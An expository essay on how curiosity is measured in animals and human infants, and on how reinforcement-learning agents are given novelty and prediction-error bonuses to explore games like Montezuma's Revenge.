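Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015) describes a 1966 study in which Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges gave more than 100 species of zoo animals wooden blocks, steel chain, dowel, rubber tubing and a crumpled ball of white paper, roughly scaled to the animal's size. They recorded how the animals looked at the objects and what they did with them. This is closer to measuring curiosity than timing how long an animal takes to eat near a new object, because an animal that ignores the object gets a low score for interest instead of a high score for boldness.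 Nearly fifty years later, nobody had repeated the survey. *Exploration and curiosity in birds* credits Glickman and Sroges with an early attempt to predict which ways of life favour exploration, and says that little work followed.

All of their animals lived in zoos, however, and about 90% of the ManyBirds subjects lived in zoos or laboratories. The ranking of species would still be right if captivity made every species bolder by the same amount, but it could be badly wrong if captivity affected some species much more than others.

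### Orangutans in the forest and in the zoo

Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, put new objects on platforms in the canopy and filmed the orangutans that visited with motion-triggered cameras. Wild orangutans in both Borneo and Sumatra came gradually closer as the objects became familiar, but avoided touching them over many encounters across several months. Orangutans in two zoos approached at once, a difference researchers call the captivity effect.

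Orangutans would rank among the most curious species if we observed them only in zoos, but near the bottom if we observed them only in the wild. *The reluctant innovator* (van Schaik, Burkart and colleagues, 2016) reports that young wild orangutans avoid exploring independently and acquire virtually all their learned skills through exploration that others prompt.

The effect extends beyond strange objects. *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (Laumer, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) covers about 12,000 occasions on which 51 Sumatran orangutans explored something in daily life. The zoo animals explored more often and used 123 different exploratory actions, compared with 63 in the wild. They also used more actions per occasion on natural objects available in both places. But a typical bout lasted 30 seconds in either setting, and each shared action appeared at about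 the same age in both. Laumer's team concludes that the species can explore in more ways than it normally does in the forest.

What brings this ability out is less clear. Zoo animals have spare time and energy because they are safe and regularly fed, and they spend more time on the ground, where both hands are free. Their experience with new objects has mostly been good, since these often come from keepers who also bring food. Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021), in *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys*, add that the wild orangutans explored the new objects only rarely, after watching a familiar human handle them. This suggests that orangutans look to others for evidence that something is safe, which humans in a zoo can provide every day.

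Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017), in *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, could separate some of these explanations because they tested 103 captive orangutans both in zoos and in rehabilitation stations, which prepare animals for release. The orangutans that responded more positively to an unfamiliar person also explored a puzzle in more varied ways, although their response to the person accounted for only 11% of the differences in exploration. The few that had spent their whole youth in the forest were slow to touch new food and objects or did not respond to them at all. They also responded less positively to people than most of the others did, however long they had lived at the station.

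These animals did not become more curious as they settled in, which suggests that safety and free time are not enough. Damerius and colleagues suggest that these conditions can increase curiosity only early in life. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few animals, some of which may have been through a traumatic capture.

### Exploration in a worm

Very simple animals explore too, although the novel-object test hardly applies to them. Kidd and Hayden describe how the roundworm *C. elegans* searches for new patches of food, but it also explores when surrounded by food. On a lawn of bacteria, it alternates between dwelling, when it moves slowly and turns often within a small area, and roaming, when it moves quickly and fairly straight. The better the food, the more it dwells. The balance depends partly on two chemical signals in its nervous system: serotonin, which prolongs dwelling,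 and a small protein called PDF, which prolongs roaming.

An animal needs some record of what is familiar to treat an object as new. Roaming needs no such record, since a worm that switched at random between roaming and dwelling would still cover new ground. One test for something closer to curiosity would be whether a worm roams less on a bacterial lawn it has already crossed than on an equally good lawn it hasn't crossed. Even if it did, the most likely explanation would be that the worm was looking for better food.

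### What the variation means for the three claims

A successful species can avoid a new object for months and still fit the weak claim that every successful mind seeks information it can soon use. A brightly coloured object on a platform may have been no use to an orangutan, and touching it is not the only way to learn about it. In Schuppli and colleagues' trials with the honey-filled log, which held a reward the animals knew, wild orangutans looked at the log in 68% of cases and touched it in only 8%. They used a tool in 43% of the cases in which they touched it. Looking and using tools let them get information while keeping their hands out of danger.

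The middle claim is that every successful mind also gathers information with no known use. The zoo orangutans seem to support it, because they investigate a great deal once they are safe and fed, as we should expect of animals with both strong neophilia and strong neophobia. But if years of treats have taught them that new things tend to be rewarding, they may be investigating because they expect a reward. The forest-raised animals at the stations are a possible exception to the claim, since they had food and safety and still held back. However, they may have been curious but still afraid, which the existing tests can't rule out.

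The novel-object test gives almost no information about the strong claim that every successful mind values knowledge as an end and will give up other rewards for it. A bird that leaves its food untouched is usually giving up a meal to avoid the object, not to learn about it. The best hint comes from the orangutans, which spent less time looking at the log when there was less fruit in the forest. Their interest evidently depended on how well fed they were, as it would if looking mattered less to them than food. But an animal could value knowledge for its own sake and still put a meal first when hungry.

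## How to test animals and children for curiosity

A bird that inspects a strange object may expect to find food in it, so we can't tell from watching it whether it is curious. A better test offers non-instrumental information, which cannot change the reward the subject will receive, and measures what the subject will do or give up to get it. In decision theory, such information has a value of zero. An agent that cares only about its reward might accept the information, but it would never work for it or give anything up to get it.

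### Working for a view or a puzzle

In the 1950s, the psychologist Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys in a box and rewarded them for choosing the right colour by opening a window so they could look out.

The monkeys may have opened the windows out of curiosity, to look for food or danger, or because the box was so dull that any change was welcome. An experimenter can test for boredom by letting some windows open onto a blank wall, since a monkey that only wants something to do should open those too. Curiosity should fade as a view becomes familiar and return when something in it changes. A search for food or danger is harder to rule out, because the monkey can't know that nothing useful will ever appear.

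Harry Harlow's monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles without getting food for it. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note in their review of research on animal curiosity, *To know or not to know?*, that monkeys did this repeatedly over many days. This persistence may not show curiosity, because a monkey that can already undo a latch has little left to learn from it. It may enjoy handling the latch, as the bees seemed to enjoy rolling balls. One control would be to swap in a latch that looks the same but opens differently. A curious monkey should spend longer on the new mechanism than on the one it has mastered.

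Ajuwon and colleagues also describe monkeys that learned to shift their gaze to bring up new pictures instead of familiar ones, even though this earned them no extra reward. Since the familiar pictures also gave them something to look at, the preference suggests that novelty itself attracted them. But looking at a picture takes little effort, and a monkey might lose interest in new pictures if seeing them meant missing a drink.

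### Choosing to know sooner

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested whether two rhesus monkeys would seek information that could not change their reward. On each trial, two coloured targets appeared on a screen, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. A few seconds later it received a big or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. One colour led to a shape that showed which drink was coming. The other led to a shape picked at random, so the monkey had to wait to find out. Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

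A monkey that knows a big drink is coming might enjoy it more, perhaps by tensing its cheeks to swish the water around. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which an informative shape always appeared well before the water. The monkey could now prepare for the drink on every trial, and its choice affected only how soon it found out. Both monkeys still preferred to know sooner. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so their preference was not just for a particular colour.

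The experimenters also recorded 47 brain cells that they took to be dopamine neurons, which fire more when a reward is better than expected. These cells responded to the target that promised information much as they did to the promise of more water, and the response was stronger in the monkey that chose information more often. This suggests that the monkeys' brains treated information as a reward, but Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that they did not identify the psychological mechanism that would explain why.

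Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, ran a similar test on thirsty mice, using smells. A mouse put its nose into one of two side ports, each of which gave water on a quarter of visits after a ten-second delay. Mice smelled odours at both ports, but only those at one port revealed whether water was coming. After five to eight weeks of training, the mice chose the informative port 68% of the time. According to The Transmitter, the version published in 2026 gives the figure as 78%.

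Mice often prefer one side to the other, so Bussell and colleagues swapped the informative and uninformative ports. Most mice switched sides to keep choosing the informative port. Four of the 33 had preferred the uninformative port at first, but they stayed on the same side after the swap, so they were probably choosing the side rather than avoiding information.

A more serious problem is that the information changed what the mice did. When the odour meant no water, they nearly always left the port, which didn't get them any more water but may have been more pleasant than waiting at a dry spout. Bussell and colleagues checked whether mice that left more often had a stronger preference for information, and found no strong correlation. This is reassuring, though making the mice stay at the port would be a better control.

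### Paying for the news

To test the strong claim, experimenters have to put a price on the information.

Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues let rhesus macaques choose between two gambles for water. Coloured columns showed how much the monkey could win from each. One gamble revealed immediately whether the monkey had won, and the other made it wait to find out. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys would choose the informative gamble even when its prize was up to 25% smaller. If each gamble had a 50% chance of winning, a monkey that chose a prize of 75 drops over one of 100 would give up an average of 12.5 drops per trial to learn the result sooner.

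Mice also gave up water for information. Bussell and colleagues kept the prize at the uninformative port at 4 drops and varied the prize at the informative one from 1 to 6. They calculated from the mice's choices that the information was worth 4 to 6 microlitres of water to a mouse, more than half of what it could expect from a visit.

Pigeons give up much more reward to learn early what is coming. *The role of inhibition in the suboptimal choice task* (Gonzalez and Blaisdell, 2021) discusses an experiment in which hungry pigeons chose between two options. One gave food 20% of the time, and a coloured light showed the bird straight away whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but its lights revealed nothing. By the twelfth session, the eight birds were choosing the 20% option on 97% of trials, even though it gave 60% less food. When the experimenters later changed the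 lights so that they no longer predicted the outcome, the birds chose the 20% option only 12% of the time. The birds could evidently tell which option gave more food, and had chosen the other one because of its signals.

### Is it curiosity or the pull of good news?

A light that is always followed by food may become attractive in its own right. A pigeon might therefore choose the 20% option because it sometimes gets to see that light, without caring whether it is uncertain about anything. If the pigeons were instead giving up food for knowledge, they would be a better example of the strong claim than any monkey.

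One way to separate the two explanations is to vary how much there is to find out. Learning the outcome removes 1 bit of uncertainty when food comes half the time, and 0.54 bits when it comes 12.5% or 87.5% of the time. A pigeon that wanted only to reduce its uncertainty should therefore want the signals equally at 12.5% and 87.5%. In a 1999 experiment by Roper and Zentall, in which both options gave the same amount of food, pigeons chose the signals 98% of the time when food was rare and only 68% when it was common. That fits the good-news explanation much better, because good news is a bigger improvement on what the pigeon expected when food is rare. However, Ajuwon and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which pigeons' preference for the signals increased with uncertainty, so the evidence is mixed.

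Another way is to offer a signal that appears only when no food is coming. An animal or child that wants to know the outcome should value this signal, because its absence is just as informative. Pigeons show little interest in such signals. Gonzalez and Blaisdell found that pigeons do notice bad news and are put off by it, although they had previously seemed to ignore it. Good news must therefore be attractive enough to outweigh a deterrent that appears four times as often.

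On this test, rats show better evidence than pigeons and starlings of wanting information for its own sake, even though they give up less reward for it. Ajuwon and colleagues report that rats preferred the informative option even when no noticeable signal announced the reward, so a rat had to infer a coming reward from the absence of the signal for no reward. Pigeons and starlings prefer information even when it leaves them with a fifth of the reward, but rats stopped choosing it when that greatly reduced their reward.

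Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that their starlings were following a foraging rule that works in the wild. A wild bird that learns there is no food can leave at once. On the 20% option it would wait ten seconds only on the one visit in five that brings food, an average of two seconds a visit, and so get 0.1 meals per second of waiting. On the 50% option it would always wait the full ten seconds and get 0.05. In the laboratory the bird can't go anywhere better, but it may still choose as if it could. This calculation leaves out the time it takes to find the next option. If the search takes more than about 3.3 seconds, the 50% option is better in the wild too, so the explanation works only if birds ignore search time when they choose.

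Goldfish are a problem for any explanation that relies only on simple learning. In one experiment they learned how the task worked but showed no preference for the informative option, although goldfish can learn to associate signals with food. This could mean that species that do prefer information have evolved something extra. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the middle claim, that every successful mind gathers information with no known use, because a fish that has no interest in early news of its next meal might still investigate a new tank.

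In nearly all these experiments the animal eventually learns the outcome, so it chooses only when to find out. The mice became indifferent to information when the wait for water fell to between one and four seconds. The Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* presents this as some evidence that animals dislike uncertainty, and adds that advance news might also make the wait more enjoyable. Either would give the mouse a reason to give something up for early information, but neither would lead it to investigate something it was content not to know.

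A stricter test offers an answer that the subject will otherwise never get. Macaques pass one version, since they prefer to learn what they would have won if they had chosen differently. Ajuwon and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of curiosity like ours comes mainly from the rhesus macaque, and leave open how much other animals share it. They suggest testing whether animals seek other kinds of information, such as facts about their companions or their habitat.

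Experiments on adults show how to remove the attraction of good news. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) reviews studies in which people inflated a virtual balloon for money, stopped, and could then find out how much more they could safely have inflated it. The computer set the limit at random each time, so knowing it didn't help in the next round, and finding out usually made people feel worse. They still spent effort, time and money to find out. In another study, people clicked joke pens that might give them an electric shock. They clicked more when they knew only that some of the pens gave shocks than when they knew which ones did. Some may have enjoyed the thrill, but uncertainty also led people to click more when the outcome was the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, which is harder to enjoy.

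### What babies look at

Researchers can't easily test whether a baby will give something up for information, so they measure where it looks and for how long. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to babies aged seven and eight months. A computer model that learned from the same sequences gave each event a probability, and the researchers defined the event's complexity as the negative logarithm of that probability. An event with a 90% chance has a complexity of about 0.15 bits, and one with a 1% chance has about 6.6 bits. The babies were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

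Kidd and colleagues conclude that babies implicitly try to take in information at a moderate rate. But babies might simply like moderate stimulation, as they might like a moderately loud noise. Moderately predictable events don't always offer something to learn. A fair coin, for example, stays moderately unpredictable forever, but there is nothing to learn from the thousandth toss. A preference for surprise would help babies learn even less. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) points out that a child who attended only to the most surprising events might get stuck on something random, such as the pattern of raindrops.

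To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can calculate how much each event contributes to learning the pattern. Suppose a star repeatedly appears on the left or right of a screen, and the baby has to learn which side it appears on 80% of the time. At first, either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. One star on the left raises the probability that left is favoured from 50% to 80%. A second raises it to 94%, and a third to 98%. If the fourth star then appears on the right, it is much more surprising than the first, because it had only about a 21% chance of appearing there, while the first star had a 50% chance of appearing on the left. But it lowers the probability that left is favoured only from 98% to 94%, so the baby learns less from it. Babies should therefore look longer at the fourth star than the first if surprise holds their attention, and longer at the first if learning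 does.

Ajuwon and colleagues report that Francesco Poli and colleagues used this approach in 2020 and found that infants looked longer at sequences that let them learn faster where the next stimulus would appear. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* applies the same approach to a series of sequences in which the early stimuli were always the most informative, and finds that infants learned to give less weight to the later ones.

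This is better evidence of curiosity than a preference for middling events. But a baby might also look longer at an informative stimulus because the stimulus takes longer to process, so longer looking may be a sign of learning even when the baby isn't trying to learn.

Stahl and Feigenson (2015) got around this by letting babies handle the objects. *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?* (Völter, Lambert and Huber, 2020) describes how infants under a year old watched a toy car appear either to roll off a surface without falling or to pass through a solid wall. The infants then preferred playing with the car to playing with a new toy, and they were quicker to learn about a sound it made. Those who had seen it float were more likely to drop it, and those who had seen it go through the wall were more likely to bang it.

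The babies seem to have been testing the property that had surprised them. Excitement at a strange event might make a baby handle the toy more, but excitement alone would not explain why the babies dropped one car and banged the other, since both events were equally impossible. Seeing a wall might also make a baby think of banging. Stahl and Feigenson controlled for this with a version in which the car stopped in front of the wall, as a real car would, and babies who saw this version were less inclined to bang the car.

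### Does curiosity help children learn?

If selection favoured curiosity because it helps the young learn, more curious babies should learn more. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* followed 60 children and found that those whose attention depended more on information gain at eight months tended to have higher IQ scores at three and a half years.

A sample of 60 gives only a rough idea of how strong such a link is. If the measured correlation were 0.3, for example, the true one could easily be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5. The link may also come from differences in how quickly babies learn, rather than from any effect of curiosity. A baby that learns quickly will be better at noticing which events are informative, and will probably do well on a later IQ test whether or not it was curious in between.

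Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants’ novel word learning*, tested more directly whether choosing what to learn about improves learning. They taught new words to infants aged 20 to 23 months. An eye-tracker let one group choose what to learn about by looking at it, while two other groups had no choice. All three groups remembered the words above chance, but the group that chose did no better than the others.

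The two findings can both be right. Quick learners could be more curious as babies even if choosing what to learn gives them no advantage. The word-learning experiment also tested only one kind of lesson, in which an adult had made sure that children could learn a word from every option. A baby's choices should matter more when it can learn nothing from many of the things it could look at. Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful about the evolutionary argument, because a child can prefer to choose its own lessons without learning more from them.

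### Looking for hidden causes

Wanting to know what will happen is different from wanting to know why something happened. Völter and colleagues suggest that to count as seeking an explanation, a search for information should follow an event that conflicts with what the animal knows, and should not bring a direct reward. Ideally, the animal would also do something that could reveal the cause, as the babies did when they dropped the floating car.

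Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii compared chimpanzees with five-year-old children in 2001. They spent six months training the chimpanzees to stand a block upright on a platform, and taught the children the same task with a short demonstration and instructions. Then they secretly swapped in a block that looked identical but would not stand. Of the 18 children, 61% inspected the bottom of the block at least once, and two asked "Why?" The chimpanzees did not examine it. Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii suggested that only humans may develop an interest in why objects have the properties they do.

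Völter and colleagues are not convinced. The children knew that the goal was to make the block stand, but the chimpanzees may have learned only a set of movements that led to food. When the block fell over, they could reasonably have concluded that they had got the movements wrong. The chimpanzees may also have got used to defective blocks in an earlier experiment. Those blocks had slightly bevelled ends, and the chimpanzees explored them about as much as the children did. Either the visible difference caught their interest, or they were curious only about the first blocks that failed.

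A fairer test would use a task that makes sense to the animal. Völter and colleagues propose a food dispenser that one day releases its food in a different way, even though the animal has done what it always does. If the animal inspected the mechanism after getting its food, it could not be doing so to get the food back.

Birds provide some evidence that exploring can be useful without being a search for explanations. In one experiment, keas and New Caledonian crows handled a set of objects before they knew that some would work as tools, and again after they had seen the task. They chose the right tool more often than chance only if they had explored the objects. But they did not change how they explored once they knew what the objects were for, which counts against the idea that they were testing hypotheses about the tools. The experiment is still good evidence that these birds pick up facts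 before they have a use for them.

Kakarikis, a kind of New Zealand parakeet, come closer to investigating a cause. After three days with a red ball, they explored a replacement most if a hidden bearing changed how it moved, and less if it only looked different. The birds may have noticed that the ball moved differently than they expected, or they may just like balls that wobble. Researchers could find out by giving the ball with the bearing to birds that had never handled the ordinary one, since those birds would have no expectation about how it should move.

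Young children readily suspect causes they can't see. In an experiment in *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, an experimenter touched both a button and a light in front of every toddler. For half of them, the light came on when her touch could have caused it, and for the others it came on by itself. When the toddlers had a turn, 13 of the 16 who had seen the light come on by itself went for the button first, compared with 6 of the 16 in the other group. Copying can't explain the difference, because the experimenter had touched the button in front of both groups. But the toddlers may have pressed it to make the light come on again, so the result is better evidence that they reason about causes than that they want to learn what the causes are.

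### Do answers satisfy curiosity?

Loewenstein's account suggests that curiosity works like hunger, in which case an answer should reduce it. If curiosity is more like a habit that rewards strengthen, a good answer should increase it. Yaniv Abir and Daphna Shohamy tested these predictions on 5,831 volunteers, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026). The volunteers saw trivia questions and questions about practical tips, such as which snack makes good kindling. They could wait for each answer or skip it, and the researchers measured curiosity by how long they were willing to wait.

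People were more curious about later questions after a satisfying answer than after a disappointing one. *Learning Reinforces Curiosity*, an earlier version of the study, reports that this happened only when the new question was related to what they had just learned. This suggests that the good answer didn't simply put them in a better mood and make them more patient, since a good mood should have made them more curious about any question.

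This doesn't show that the comparison with hunger is wrong, because someone who learns which snack burns well has no further need to ask that question, even if the answer makes them wonder about other snacks. It does suggest that experience shapes what people are curious about, and perhaps how curious they are. An animal may therefore fail a test of curiosity because it has rarely found out anything worth knowing, which is another reason to compare animals with different upbringings before concluding that a species isn't curious.

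### Which claim each test can support

A positive result in any of these tests would be one example in favour of the claim beside it.

| Test | Claim it can support | What the experimenter must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Working for a view or a puzzle | Middle | Boredom, a search for food or danger, enjoyment of the activity |
| Choosing free news of a reward | Middle, for one narrow kind of information | Preparing for the reward, leaving early, attraction to good news |
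| Giving up reward for that news | Strong | Attraction to good news, a foraging rule that misfires, dislike of waiting in doubt |
| Paying for useless or unwelcome answers | Strong | A hope that the answer will be useful later, enjoyment of risk |
| Looking longer when there is more to learn | Middle, but weakly | Slower processing, a taste for moderate stimulation |
| Testing an object that broke expectations | Middle | General excitement, copying, a liking for how the object moves |
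| Searching for a hidden cause | Middle, and a wish for explanations in particular | An attempt to restore a lost reward |
| Waiting for answers to trivia questions | Strong, but only at the price of a short wait | A practical use for the answer, having nothing better to do |

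## How to reward a machine for novelty and surprise

Engineers can give a machine a motive to explore, then see how it behaves. They started doing this mainly because programs that learn by trial and error do very badly when reward is rare.

An agent following ε-greedy, a common exploration rule, usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. Before it has found any reward, no action looks better than another, so it moves more or less at random. Suppose a door opens only after 20 correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time. The chance of opening it at random is about one in a trillion, so an agent that made a million attempts a day would need about 3,000 years on average. Every attempt before the door opens earns zero reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

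The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches for keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent moving at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room, one of 24 in the first level, once every few million.

### Adding a bonus to the task reward

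An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The usual method is to add it to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where β is a positive weight that the designer chooses.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.2 for each trip along its usual route, which is so familiar that its intrinsic reward is practically zero. A side corridor gives no task reward, but the Nth visit brings an intrinsic reward of 1/√N, which is multiplied by β. The robot compares only the immediate rewards. If β is 0.1, it never enters the corridor. If β is 0.5, it goes in six times before the usual route becomes the better choice. If β is 2, it goes in 99 times.

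The weight therefore sets how much task reward the agent will give up for novelty. An engineer can raise it to build a machine that seems to fit the strong claim, but the machine really fits only if the bonus rewards information itself, rather than something that tends to accompany it.

*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) describes several drawbacks of adding an exploration bonus to the task reward with a fixed weight. The designer has to choose the weight before knowing how much exploration the task needs. The bonus also shrinks as the agent learns, but the agent's estimate of how good a place is lags behind, so the agent may explore for too long or get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring places. The paper proposes learning separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses, and adding them only when choosing an action. The designer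 can then change the weight at any time, or set it to zero, without retraining the agent.

### Counting visits

A bonus of 1/√N works well in a building with a few corridors. In a video game, hardly any screen appears twice in exactly the same form, so nearly everything looks new for ever. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which also takes account of similar screens:

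1. A model that has learned from all the screens so far gives the current screen a probability ρ.
2. The model then learns from this screen, which raises the probability to ρ′.
3. The pseudo-count is N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ).
4. The agent receives a weighted bonus of 0.05 ÷ √(N̂ + 0.01).

The formula in step 3 gives the number of past visits that would produce the same rise in probability if the model were keeping a tally. For example, if a screen has appeared 3 times in 100, a tally gives it a probability of 0.03, which rises to 4/101 after another appearance, and the formula returns 3. A model that recognises similarities between screens might give a screen it has never seen a probability of 0.02, rising to 0.03 after the first visit. The pseudo-count is then about 1.9, as if the agent had already been there about twice. The bonus is 0.5 when the pseudo-count is zero, about 0.05 when it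 is one, and about 0.005 when it is a hundred.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for the far side was almost zero when the chicken first reached it, and it stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken occupied far more often. Both pseudo-counts were a fraction of the real number of visits, but they could still be used to set a bonus, which only needs to fall as a place becomes familiar.

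They also proved, for a broad class of models, that 1/√N̂ is at least as large as the information the model gains from the screen. A count bonus should therefore encourage at least as much exploration as a reward for information gain. But the bonus is only an upper limit on that gain, so it can be large even when the model learns very little from the screen.

### Predicting what happens next

Another approach is to reward the agent when its predictions fail. The obvious version predicts every pixel of the next screen, but then an agent watching leaves move in a breeze would find them endlessly rewarding. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to make the agent ignore such things:

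1. A neural network turns each screen s into a list of features φ(s).
2. An inverse model uses the features before and after an action to work out which action the agent took. Training adjusts the features to make this easier, so they have no reason to include leaves that the agent can't move.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
4. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the squared error, (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖², where s′ is the next screen and η sets the scale.

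The features should ideally include things that the agent can't control but that may affect it, such as an approaching car. Step 2 does little to encourage this, because the car's movement doesn't help work out what the agent did. An agent trained this way might therefore ignore something it badly needs to know about.

Pathak's team tried the method in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. When agents started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, those with the bonus always learned to find it, and those without a bonus never did. At 350 steps, agents with the bonus succeeded in two-thirds of the training runs, while agents with no bonus or with a bonus for errors in predicting pixels never did. When random noise filled 40% of the view, the method still solved the 270-step version, but the pixel-predicting agent did much worse.

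They also trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with the bonus as its only reward. It got through more than 30% of the level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying sent it back to places it could already predict. But it could not get past a pit 38% of the way through, which requires a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent gets no bonus for what lies beyond the pit until it reaches the other side, so it has to make the first crossing by luck.

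### The noisy screen

Suppose the agent can visit either a screen that shows coin flips or a corridor that it can learn to predict. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction for the next flip is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. In the corridor the error also starts at 0.25, but it halves with each visit.

| Visit | Error at the screen | Error in the corridor |
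|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |

From the second visit on, an agent that seeks surprise prefers the screen, and it will watch the coin flips forever. It learns nothing from them, so it isn't curious under the definition of curiosity as a motive to gain information. It seeks prediction error, and doing so resembles curiosity only where errors shrink with experience.

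Pathak's features help with noise that the agent can't influence, but not with noise that its own actions can trigger. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach the goal, while agents with only the task reward never found it. Adding the television slowed the curious agents' learning drastically, although some still learned to reach the goal after much longer training.

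Researchers can create the same problem as a noisy screen by accident. In Montezuma's Revenge, they often make the game repeat the player's last action at random, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a winning sequence. At the edge of a room, the agent then can't predict whether one more step will take it through the door. Burda's team observed an agent rewarded for prediction errors going back and forth between two rooms, collecting a bonus from this uncertainty.

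One remedy is to reward the agent for how fast its prediction errors fall instead of how large they are. The agent then gets no reward for watching coin flips, because its predictions of them don't improve, but this rate is harder to measure than the size of the errors.

### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues proposed, gives the agent a prediction problem that has no chance in it:

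1. Create a neural network f with random settings and never change them. It turns any screen x into a list of numbers, which have no particular meaning.
2. Train another network, f̂, to produce the same numbers on the screens that the agent sees.
3. Give the agent the remaining error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², as its bonus.

The error tends to be small on screens like those f̂ has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. To demonstrate this, Burda's team trained f̂ on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of some other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error was on new pictures of it. Ordinary training didn't generalise so far that f̂ copied f on every possible screen, which would have ended the bonus everywhere.

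The coin screen now loses its attraction because it shows only two pictures, heads and tails, and f gives each a fixed list of numbers that f̂ can learn. The agent no longer has to predict which picture comes next. A television with thousands of channels could still hold the agent's attention for a long time, because each new picture would be unfamiliar even if it had nothing to do with the task.

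### What happened in the games

Early learning agents scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. With pseudo-counts, Bellemare's agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points. Random network distillation then became the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

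Burda's team compared it with agents that had no bonus, and with agents that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, on six games where reward is rare:

| Game | Random network distillation | No bonus | Next-screen prediction | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
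| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

The bonus made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, and little or no difference in the other three games. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had trouble planning ahead. The level has six doors but only four keys, each key works once, and the agent must save two keys for the last two doors. To do that, it has to leave some easy doors shut and give up the points for opening them. The bonus for saving keys was too small to encourage this, and the agent did it only rarely.

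In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the task reward and trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game score only to measure the results. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well in some games just by staying alive. The agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on which features they predicted. In Breakout, hitting more bricks makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, so an agent that looks for unpredictable patterns also scores points. When agents trained on prediction error played both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game software.

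This is good evidence that seeking surprise can produce useful skills, but random play is easy to beat, and the agents did worse than random in some games. Burda's team also suggest that games might suit such agents because designers lead players from one new thing to the next and put points along the way. Novelty and reward may be much less closely linked in a forest, which nobody designed.

Results from different laboratories were also hard to compare because each used its own learning program and amount of training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) therefore added several bonuses to the same strong game-playing agent, Rainbow, and gave each version 200 million frames of play. On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and random network distillation both averaged about 5,000 points and easily beat ε-greedy. On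 the other six games known for rare reward, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, which beat them all on Gravitar. Across 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and hurt about as much in others. Adjusting the settings on different games did not change this overall result, nor did training for a billion frames on the hard ones.

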